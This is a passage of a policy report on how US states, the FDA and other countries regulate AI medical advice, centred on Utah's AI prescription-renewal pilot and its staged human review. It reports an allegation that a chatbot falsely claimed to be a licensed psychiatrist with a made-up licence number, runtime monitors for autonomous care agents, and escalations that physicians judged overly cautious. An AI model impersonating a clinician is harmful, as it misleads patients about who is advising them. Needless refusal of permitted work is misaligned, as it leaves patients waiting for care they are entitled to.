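California's new law, AB 1979, comes closer to a general rule on AI advice. The California Nurses Association sponsored it, and the governor signed it on September 30, 2026, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. Paubox, which sells secure email to healthcare organisations, says the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Legislators weakened the bill's language on review as it advanced. The April version, which the Medical Board of California analysed in May, would have required offices to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the output of decision-support software. A licensed professional would also have had to use independent judgement "when reviewing and approving" decisions based on that output. By July, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the bill only required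 offices to take reasonable steps to ensure that their professionals kept the ability to exercise independent judgement. Nurses who are free to rewrite drafts keep that ability even if they rarely change one.

Epic opposed the bill outright, while Kaiser Permanente, Scripps Health and the hospital association opposed it unless legislators amended it. The hospital association later became neutral.

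A stricter provision in the July version bars offices from using AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that the law reserves for licensed people. Holland & Knight describe the signed law in much the same way. The medical board holds that only a licensed human may practise medicine in California and that AI may not diagnose or treat patients. California also prohibits unlicensed phone staff from deciding when a caller with symptoms needs to see a professional. Telling the dizzy man to skip his tablets, or that he can safely wait until Monday, therefore probably requires a licence. If so, software that sent him that advice on its own would break the law, even with AB 3030's disclaimer.

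A hospital could still argue about the word "independently", pointing out that clinicians wrote the chatbot's flowcharts, read a sample of its conversations and can contact any patient it has misled. But the law firm Holland & Knight warns that human review may not provide meaningful protection if it is nominal, comes too late or can't change the recommendation. This is the firm's prediction, as no court will have applied the provision before it takes effect.

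The July version lets offices automate communication that involves no professional judgement, such as reminders, notices that a record has changed, and help finding information. This is close to asking whether a message involves new judgement, the test that works best for separating administrative messages from clinical ones. Software could tell a patient that his potassium result has arrived, but probably not what it means for him, even if the hospital claimed it was only helping him find information.

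Assemblymember Mia Bonta, the bill's author, conceded that having a human involved "is not a panacea", citing a 2023 study in which biased AI advice reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73% to 62%. Yet the July version doesn't require offices to measure whether their clinicians catch the AI's mistakes. It protects clinicians' freedom to disagree with the software, which helps only if they notice that something is wrong.

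Existing licensing law may also apply to AI advice. On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board filed a complaint against Character Technologies, the maker of a consumer chatbot platform. According to Holland & Knight, the complaint was the first by a state medical board to accuse an AI chatbot of practising medicine without authorisation. The board alleges that a character called Emilie claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist, gave a made-up licence number and offered psychiatric assessments. The company replies that its characters are fictional and that its platform carries disclaimers. A ruling against the company would show that disclaimers do not always protect a chatbot's maker, but it would be less relevant to a hospital tool that never claims to be human.

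### When software for patients becomes a medical device

State licensing law governs who may practise medicine, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Congress narrowed the definition of a device in 2016. FDA slides list several kinds of software that the new definition excludes, including software for the administrative support of a healthcare facility, so a bot that only sends bills is outside the FDA's control.

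The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions that software supporting clinical decisions must meet to be exempt from regulation as a medical device. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work from medical information such as symptoms, test results and guidelines. Its recommendations must go to a health professional. The professional must be able to check the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

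Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers fails the third condition for exemption, and the FDA states that it meets the definition of a device. Removing the clinician can therefore change a product's legal status even if the text stays the same. Software that suggests to a nurse that a patient's tablets may be causing dizziness, and shows her the evidence, might be exempt, but software that sends the same recommendation straight to the patient is a device.

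Clinician review does not guarantee the exemption. The FDA considers software for urgent, critical decisions to fail the fourth condition, because a professional is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. It also recommends that the software point out missing or unexpected information. For the dizzy man, the software might alert the nurse that nobody has measured his blood pressure standing up. The FDA expects a reviewer to have the time and evidence to disagree, which is more than AB 3030 requires of someone who reads a message.

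The FDA has chosen not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk software that counts as a device, including some that patients use. In January 2026 it also relaxed its approach to software for professionals. It now doesn't enforce the device rules for such software when it recommends a single option, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation, but the law firm Covington (2026) concluded that it was not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

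MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. By then, several health systems had added chatbots that discuss symptoms to their portals. The chatbots' vendors may be relying on the FDA's decision not to enforce its rules against some patient software, or on the view that their products give information rather than recommendations. That would give a company good reason to stress that its chatbot "does not diagnose", as Hartford does, but telling someone to go to urgent care is still a recommendation.

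### What the FDA may do next

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until October 19. The FDA said the paper was neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. Patients, providers and companies sent hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

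Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes how the FDA could rank products by how much they do on their own and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Autonomy would range from showing a risk score to prescribing a drug. The FDA is also considering how to test whole conversations, because a chatbot can begin with general information and end by telling the patient what to do, a change that a test of single answers would miss.

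Who reads the output matters too. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* explains that patients may rely more heavily on a questionable response than clinicians, who may recognise the problem and compare the response with other information. Developers might have to show that a product recognises urgent situations, explains uncertainty and keeps to its intended purpose. They could test it on past cases, or in a real clinic without showing anyone its answers, before it affects a patient's care.

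The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Patients would get useful products sooner, but some would receive errors before monitoring found them. The risk would depend largely on how closely the company monitors, since a small daily sample like Hartford's is slow to reveal rare faults.

### Rules in other countries

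European law regulates automated decisions as well as products. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a general right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include explicit consent. A hospital could argue that advice is not a decision because the patient can ignore it. That argument is weaker when the software decides whether the patient gets an appointment this week, because the patient can't overrule it.

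The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that humans be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. These systems generally include AI medical devices that need outside certification. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to guard against automation bias. Effective oversight does not require a human to approve every output, so a hospital might comply by monitoring the system and being able to stop it. The duties for such devices did not yet apply in late 2026.

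In 2022, China's National Health Commission issued trial rules for online care that forbade AI software from replacing physicians in diagnosis and treatment and banned automatically generated prescriptions. Argentina's medical regulator, by contrast, worked with the AI company Certuma to let the company's chatbot website offer medical advice and prescriptions, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine*.

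### Washington's plans for autonomous care

The Trump administration wants AI to do more of a clinician's work. The Spokesman-Review reported in May 2026 that officials were discussing how to regulate independent AI doctors, though neither the FDA nor any state licensing board then allowed a fully autonomous AI to practise medicine. Mehmet Oz, who runs the federal agency for Medicare and Medicaid, said in March that officials were in talks to bring AI agents to "every beneficiary" by the end of the year. He cited the shortage of rural doctors.

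The federal government is already funding work towards this goal. In January 2026, its health research agency, ARPA-H, announced ADVOCATE, a programme to develop AI for people with heart disease. The planned services included scheduling appointments, recommending diets, and writing and changing prescriptions (American Hospital Association, 2026). ARPA-H has since chosen the teams and committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of the four-year, $62.7 million programme.

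Three teams will build agents that support people with heart failure between visits, provide some care autonomously and call in a human when necessary. They must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of receiving their contracts. ARPA-H argues for autonomy on the grounds that nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist. A rule requiring prompt review by a specialist could leave patients there without any advice, though a nurse or a doctor in another county could also review it.

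Where ADVOCATE removes the clinician, it adds automated checks on the model. One of the teams, Updoc, plans to have software check every action its AI proposes against clinician-written rules before the action takes place. This should stop a dose that exceeds an approved limit, but it will probably be worse at detecting that the AI never asked about fainting. Stanford University is building a separate supervisory system to detect unsafe recommendations in real time. It first filters out unusual outputs, then applies fixed rules, and finally uses a slower AI auditor that explains its judgement on each claim.

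Kaiser Permanente will help to test the agents in its hospitals and clinics, first in "shadow mode", where they run alongside normal care without directing it, and later in randomised trials. Such trials could compare the agents with human care, which has not been done for today's chatbots. But Kaiser treats many of its patients in California, where AB 1979 also applies. FDA authorisation would allow a company to sell the agent as a device, but would not by itself settle whether AB 1979 allows a Californian clinic to let the agent change a prescription independently.

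States can loosen their own rules too. Utah has suspended some licensing requirements for its AI prescription pilots, and the Cicero Institute, a think tank, is promoting a model bill that would let other states set up similar pilots. The Spokesman-Review reports that Joe Lonsdale, the investor behind Cicero, is also a main funder of Certuma, which hopes to build the first FDA-approved independent AI physician. Legislators should know about his financial interest when Cicero presents its evidence, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

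### Could an AI earn a licence?

Regulators could loosen control without abandoning it by licensing AI somewhat as states license doctors. The FDA's discussion paper raises the related idea of an evaluation process modelled on how physicians are evaluated and credentialed. An AI might pass an examination, work under supervision, and then gain permission to perform particular tasks alone.

The analogy to licensing doctors has some appeal because nobody tests a young doctor on every patient she will ever meet. Examiners test a sample of her knowledge, and senior colleagues watch her work until they trust her. A chatbot that can receive any question cannot be tested on every possible conversation either. A licence limited to certain tasks would also be more precise than a general claim that a product is safe.

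Passing an exam is weaker evidence of ability in a model than in a person. AI systems have passed medical licensing exams, yet in the Oxford study, people who used chatbots made no better decisions than people who used Google. A person who can explain ketoacidosis in an exam will usually recognise it in an ordinary description of a sick child, but a model may not. An AI licence would therefore have to depend more on conversations with ordinary patients than on written questions.

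If chatbots were licensed as doctors are, the licensing body would have to decide which updates require a new examination, because a vendor can replace the underlying model overnight. Suspension puts pressure on a careless doctor because she has a career to lose. Suspending software would put pressure only on the people who sell or use it, so a licence would still need to name a company or clinician responsible for the advice.

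### Where professional bodies stand

Doctors' organisations mostly accept AI as a tool but object to it replacing clinical judgement. The American College of Physicians, for example, opposes unreviewed prescription renewals. The American Medical Association's *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine* calls for risk-based oversight of generative AI devices. This could allow some low-risk messages to go out unreviewed, but it leaves open the hardest question, which is who decides that a message is low-risk.

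The Federation of State Medical Boards adopted recommendations on AI in clinical care in 2024, as the Medical Board of California notes. Under this guidance, a physician who chooses to use AI is responsible for responding appropriately to the AI's recommendations. This principle works well when she reviews drafts and can reject them, but it is much harder to apply to messages she never saw. A board could discipline her for agreeing to use a badly tested system, but it could hardly discipline her for how she responded to one of those messages.

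In its 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health, the World Health Organization says that humans should remain in control of healthcare systems and medical decisions. A hospital could take this to mean that clinicians must approve each recommendation, or only that they must supervise the system and be able to switch it off. General principles like this one rule out unsupervised AI, but they don't settle when a clinician must review a recommendation before it is sent to the patient.

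Professional bodies, like vendors, have a stake in whether software does their members' work. A nurses' union that sponsors a law on human judgement is protecting jobs as well as patients. But clinicians know from experience what goes wrong with patient messages.

### Can a disclaimer stand in for review?

AB 3030 treats a disclaimer as an alternative to review, so it matters whether the two protect patients equally well. In its discussion paper, the FDA similarly considered whether a "talk to your doctor" notice makes information for patients any less directive.

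Unlike clinician review, a disclaimer tells patients whether they are dealing with a person or an AI, which they may care about even if the advice is perfect. Nearly all the patients in the safety-net survey emphasised transparency. Disclosure doesn't appear to ruin patients' experience either. People in the earlier experiment still tended to prefer AI-written messages after learning who had written them, though by a smaller margin. Health systems that don't disclose their use of AI for fear of a backlash may be worrying too much.

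Telling patients that advice came from AI may not make them much safer. A notice prevents harm only if the patient reads it, becomes more doubtful as a result, and can check the advice before acting. In the experiment by Landrum and colleagues, people found advice from an "AI nurse" only modestly less credible than the same advice from a human nurse. They were judging advice to a fictional patient, so the experiment can't show how many people would act differently.

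Physicians reviewing drafts in the simulated inbox caught only about a third of the faulty ones. To prevent as much harm as that review, a disclaimer would have to lead about a third of the patients who would otherwise follow dangerous advice to check with someone before acting on it. A standard notice is unlikely to have that effect, given how little the label changed people's ratings.

A disclaimer also casts the same doubt on every message, whereas a nurse can correct the bad ones and approve the rest. It could do harm if it makes patients hesitate when the AI correctly tells them to go to the emergency department. Telling a patient that software wrote his message also doesn't help him notice an omission, such as a failure to mention fainting.

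An office could write a more useful notice than the law requires, one that tells patients what to doubt and what to do about it. For the dizzy man, it might state that no clinician has read the answer, that the software has no reading of his blood pressure when he stands, and that he should call for help at once if he faints. The notice needs testing, just as the advice does, to make sure the software identifies the right gaps.

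AB 3030 also requires instructions for reaching a human, which may protect him better than the disclaimer does. If the number under his message connects him to a nurse on Friday night, she can ask whether he has fallen and tell him what to do about Saturday's tablet. But the law doesn't specify when anyone must answer, and the contact can be any employee or "other appropriate person", so a receptionist who answers on Monday morning would apparently be enough.

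## Can the review requirement be relaxed in stages?

California's laws don't describe how a medical office could move from reviewing every AI message to reviewing only some. Utah has written such a plan for prescription renewals. In its pilot with Doctronic, physicians start by approving every renewal the AI recommends before it reaches the pharmacy. Later they would check each renewal after it goes to the pharmacy, and eventually only a sample. Renewing a prescription is a much narrower task than answering whatever a patient types into a portal, and doctors dispute that renewals are administrative work. But the pilot's rules and some of its early results are public.

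### What the state agreed to

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, the state and the company signed it in October 2025. It runs for 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more, and either side can end it at any time.

While the waiver lasts, Utah's licensing division will not act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI authorises a prescription renewal. The division also will not take certain disciplinary action against the clinician named on the prescription, as long as she only lends her name and has no direct contact with the patient. The waiver does not cover Doctronic's other services, and injured patients can still sue. However, Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical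 malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

The AI may renew prescriptions for 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. The list includes antidepressants, contraceptives, diabetes tablets, blood thinners and common blood-pressure tablets such as amlodipine and lisinopril. The AI may not handle controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment plan. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

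According to the office's May memo, the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust by blood test. In the same memo, the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and banning the AI from renewing short, tapering courses of steroids on its own. Several clinical experts had reviewed the list before launch, and flecainide was still on it, so even specialists evidently find it difficult to decide which drugs are safe to include.

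To get a renewal, a patient proves his identity and photographs his pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the photograph against Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, and sends the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then questions the patient about his health, including whether the drug is working and whether he has any allergies. Anything complex, contradictory or outside the guidelines should also go to a physician. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI.

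If the man with the dizziness asked Doctronic for more tablets and mentioned the dizziness, the AI should escalate his case. But if he had grown used to it and answered that he felt fine, the AI would probably have no reason to escalate.

### The three phases

For the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000 patients, renewals go straight to the pharmacy and physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, along with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases.

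Under the agreement, physicians check prescriptions for 250 patients in total. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in JAMA Health Forum, gives the same figure. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, relaying Politico, instead reported that physicians would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. Because the state's list has nine classes, that would have required 2,250 checks. With 250 patients spread over 192 drugs, the AI could reach the second phase before a physician had checked any renewals of some drugs.

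Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a 10% review sample for the second phase, but the agreement requires physicians to review every decision in that phase. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the numbers may still change.

How much the second phase protects a patient depends on whether the clinician can act before the harm occurs. Reviewing a decision afterwards protects patients better in this pilot than it would in a portal, because the patient is already taking the drug and a mistaken renewal often does its damage over weeks. A physician who reads the case the next day can phone the patient before he has taken many more tablets. For the child with ketoacidosis, a check the next day would be far too late.

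### The first results

In May 2026 the state released data from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations and wanted more information, such as lab results, for the other 9%. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of requests. The pilot was still in its first phase, so the data probably cover no more than 250 patients, although one patient can renew several drugs.

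For every 100 requests, the AI recommended 72 renewals, and physicians questioned six or seven of them (9%). Without review, those six or seven would have gone to the pharmacy.

Most of those renewals might have been appropriate. A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information, and usually disagreed with the first. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of cases at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. If that figure refers to the renewals the AI recommended, neither physician considered the renewal appropriate in about two of every 100 requests.

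The 97% is biased in the AI's favor, though, because the reported second reading covered only the cases in which the first physician had objected. It could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also give the second physician some renewals that the first had approved.

Even 91% agreement is a poor measure of how well the AI spots patients who need more than a routine renewal. Physicians judged 69% of the escalations to be right, or about 19 of the 28 in every 100 requests. Adding the six or seven questionable renewals gives about 26 requests that a physician would not simply have renewed, and the AI recommended renewing about a quarter of them. Approving every request would have matched the physicians about 74% of the time, compared with about 85% for Doctronic's AI. These estimates assume that physicians would have renewed the prescriptions in the cases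 they called "overly cautious".

The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about something, they may not have noticed the omission. Physicians in the simulated inbox missed most of the errors they were shown. The state has since begun an independent review.

Other early evidence is mildly reassuring. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and that disagreements between the AI and physicians carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. An outside red team had found possible vulnerabilities, which the office thought were unlikely to hurt typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of the work of measuring them for later phases.

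### The call to stop it

Eleven of the medical licensing board's 14 members signed the April letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. At a meeting in March, several members had said the pilot was essentially practising medicine without a license, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). The chair, Alan Smith, said, "I'm just very afraid that nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths." Members also worried about liability, and learned that a physician could not opt her patients out because Doctronic sells directly to them.

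The state refused a day later. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every decision. They added that the AI would have to demonstrate consistent safety before the next phase, and that they could change or cancel the pilot at any time.

This is a good answer to the fear that patients were in immediate danger, but it doesn't address the later phases, which remove the safeguard it relies on. The American College of Physicians objects to those later phases and believes that no number of good results in the first phase would justify the second. The state believes results should decide, and it has the stronger argument if the results can reveal the harm that doctors fear.

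The two sides have since set up a joint working group. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), published in November, reports that the state kept the pilot but removed two drugs from the list. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, still said that a physician approved every renewal in the pilot. The original 12-month term ended later that month, and neither report mentions an extension. So by the autumn of 2026 the pilot had apparently produced no evidence about renewals sent to patients without prior review.

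### What a clean record proves

Suppose the second phase begins and nobody is seriously harmed. The calculation used for Hartford's 400 conversations also gives the highest rate of serious harm that is still plausible here. If each of *n* renewals has the same small risk *p*, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a value very close to 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

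| Cases with no serious harm | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 250 (Doctronic's first phase) | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 400 (Hartford's pilot) | 0.75%, or 1 in 133 |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two phases) | 0.24%, or 1 in 417 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

Even if 250 renewals cause no serious injuries, the true rate could still be 1 in 83, which no medical office would accept. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 renewals without a serious injury, or about 4,700 if one occurs.

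Even these figures are optimistic. In the first phase, a physician stops the renewals she considers unsafe, so the absence of injuries reflects the decisions of both the AI and the physician. To measure the safety of the AI alone, the state has to count the recommendations that would have caused harm, and it can count only those that reviewers notice. If reviewers notice a third of them, as in the simulated inbox, finding none in 3,000 cases rules out only rates of harmful recommendations above about 0.3%.

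The rule also assumes that future cases resemble past ones. If five of the first 250 patients took a blood thinner and none of those five was harmed, the true rate of harm for patients on blood thinners could still be as high as 45%, using the exact formula that such a small number requires. An average over all 250 patients, most of them low-risk, would not show this.

The third phase has the same weakness as Hartford's daily sample. If the AI issued 1,000 renewals a month and one was dangerous, a 10% sample would include a dangerous renewal about once every ten months, and a 5% sample about once every 20. The reviews are also monthly, so a patient with a 30-day supply could finish it before anyone reviewed the renewal. Physicians could do better by reading every renewal of the riskiest drugs and every case in which the patient reported a new symptom. They would still need a random sample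 of the rest, because only a random sample can reveal errors that nobody thought to look for.

### When the software changes

All of this evidence applies to the version of the software that was tested. Adam Oskowitz, a physician and co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians considered 31% of its escalations overly cautious. That would save some patients a wait. But a system that escalates less often will probably approve more renewals it should have escalated, and the 91% agreement rate would no longer apply. The state's office has said it isn't in a hurry to reduce overcaution.

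The agreement includes plans for regular updates to the AI's guidelines and safety settings, but doesn't provide for a return to the first phase after an update. Health law scholar Michelle Mello has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it faced at the start.

After a small correction, a company could reasonably run the new version on stored cases and have physicians read those in which its decision changes. Starting again from zero each time would be excessive and might discourage the company from fixing known faults. Testing on stored cases is quick, but it can't fully replace new cases, because a new model may ask questions that the patients in the stored conversations never answered. Changing the underlying model should therefore bring back prior review for at least a few hundred patients.

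### Physicians in the conversation

A physician can check a renewal as a single decision. Advice in a conversation is harder to check because the patient may act on something the AI wrote five messages earlier. Two studies addressed this by including doctors in the conversation.

In a study Google conducted in 2026, its research chatbot AMIE interviewed 98 clinic patients before their appointments while physicians watched live. The physicians made some corrections but never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. This shows that a clinic can let an AI talk to real patients and still step in before they leave with bad advice. By the rule of three, however, the true rate of conversations that need to be stopped could still be as high as about 3%. The study also had no comparison group of patients who went without the chatbot, so it can't show whether the chatbot left patients better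 off.

Live monitoring occupies a clinician for at least the length of the conversation, so it makes sense as an early stage but not as a permanent arrangement. A supervisor could later watch several conversations at once, but she would then face the same problem as a clinician with a queue of drafts.

Alan, a French health insurer, tested an AI called Mo in 2024 in a medical chat that doctors already staffed. Over three weeks, it randomly assigned 926 conversations to proceed with or without the AI, a comparison that Google's study lacked. Patients were slightly more satisfied when the AI took part. Doctors rated 95% of the 298 conversations that Mo completed as good or excellent, and about 15 lower. The design is attractive because a doctor is already available if the AI gets stuck. But the trial compared patients' experience, and with 298 conversations it was far too small to compare rates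 of serious harm.

### What a defensible scheme needs

A staged scheme should start with a narrow task and count each kind of case separately. Utah would have done better to set a separate quota for each class of medicine, as Becker's mistakenly reported it had. The number of cases required should also depend on how much harm a mistake could do. In Utah's newer pilot with Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes eight creams and gels for acne, physicians approve prescriptions before they are sent for only the first 100 patients. HealthDay reports that physicians review prescriptions for the next 400 patients weekly, after the AI has sent them, and at least 10% of prescriptions monthly after that. Even if none of the first 100 patients is harmed, the true rate of harm could plausibly be 3%. Those numbers would be indefensible for a blood thinner, but the most likely harm from the acne treatments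 is red or peeling skin.

The people who judge the results should have no stake in them. They should read cases without knowing what the AI decided, and compare its decisions with those of ordinary medical offices on similar requests, since these offices often renew prescriptions after only a cursory check. Utah has taken steps toward independent evaluation. A physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions, and KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that third-party evaluators will help oversee the expanded program, which includes two large health systems.

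Someone also has to decide in advance which results would end or reverse a phase. Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure, such as the share of requests the AI approves and how often physicians agree, but sets no minimum score. The measures added in the third phase include patient satisfaction and speed. The state can cancel the pilot at any time, but officials who have promoted a program may put off ending it. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes another new pilot, in which August AI will renew prescriptions under a similar sequence of prior and later review. HealthDay adds that August AI needs written approval before it reduces human oversight. This requirement prevents the pilot from advancing automatically, but doesn't specify what results it must achieve first.

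Suppose the state tolerates one serious harm per 1,000 patients and agrees to suspend the second phase if four of that phase's 1,000 patients are seriously harmed. An AI that caused serious harm at exactly the tolerated rate would trigger this rule by chance only about 2% of the time, while one that caused it at five times that rate would trigger it about 73% of the time. Because the rule would miss the more dangerous AI in more than a quarter of cases, the state should also investigate each serious harm as it happens.

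All of these rules depend on someone finding out about the harm. Doctronic must report complaints and any bad outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", and its patients get contact details for complaining to the state. But a patient who faints while taking a renewed drug will probably go to an emergency department, where nobody may know that an AI renewed it. The company could phone every patient in the second phase a few weeks after the renewal, or the state could match renewals against hospital records. A medical office is more likely to learn of harm because its patients tend to come back.

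Much of this would transfer to a patient portal, though it would favour large organisations. Suppose one message in 1,000 is from someone who feels dizzy on a blood-pressure tablet. A system with 5 million messages a year would collect 3,000 such cases in about seven months. At the Dutch hospital's 153 seconds per reply, reviewing them would take clinicians about 130 hours, most of which they would have spent on those patients anyway. A practice with 10,000 messages a year would need 300 years to collect as many, so it would have to rely on evidence from larger systems, whose patients, records and nearby clinics may differ from its own.
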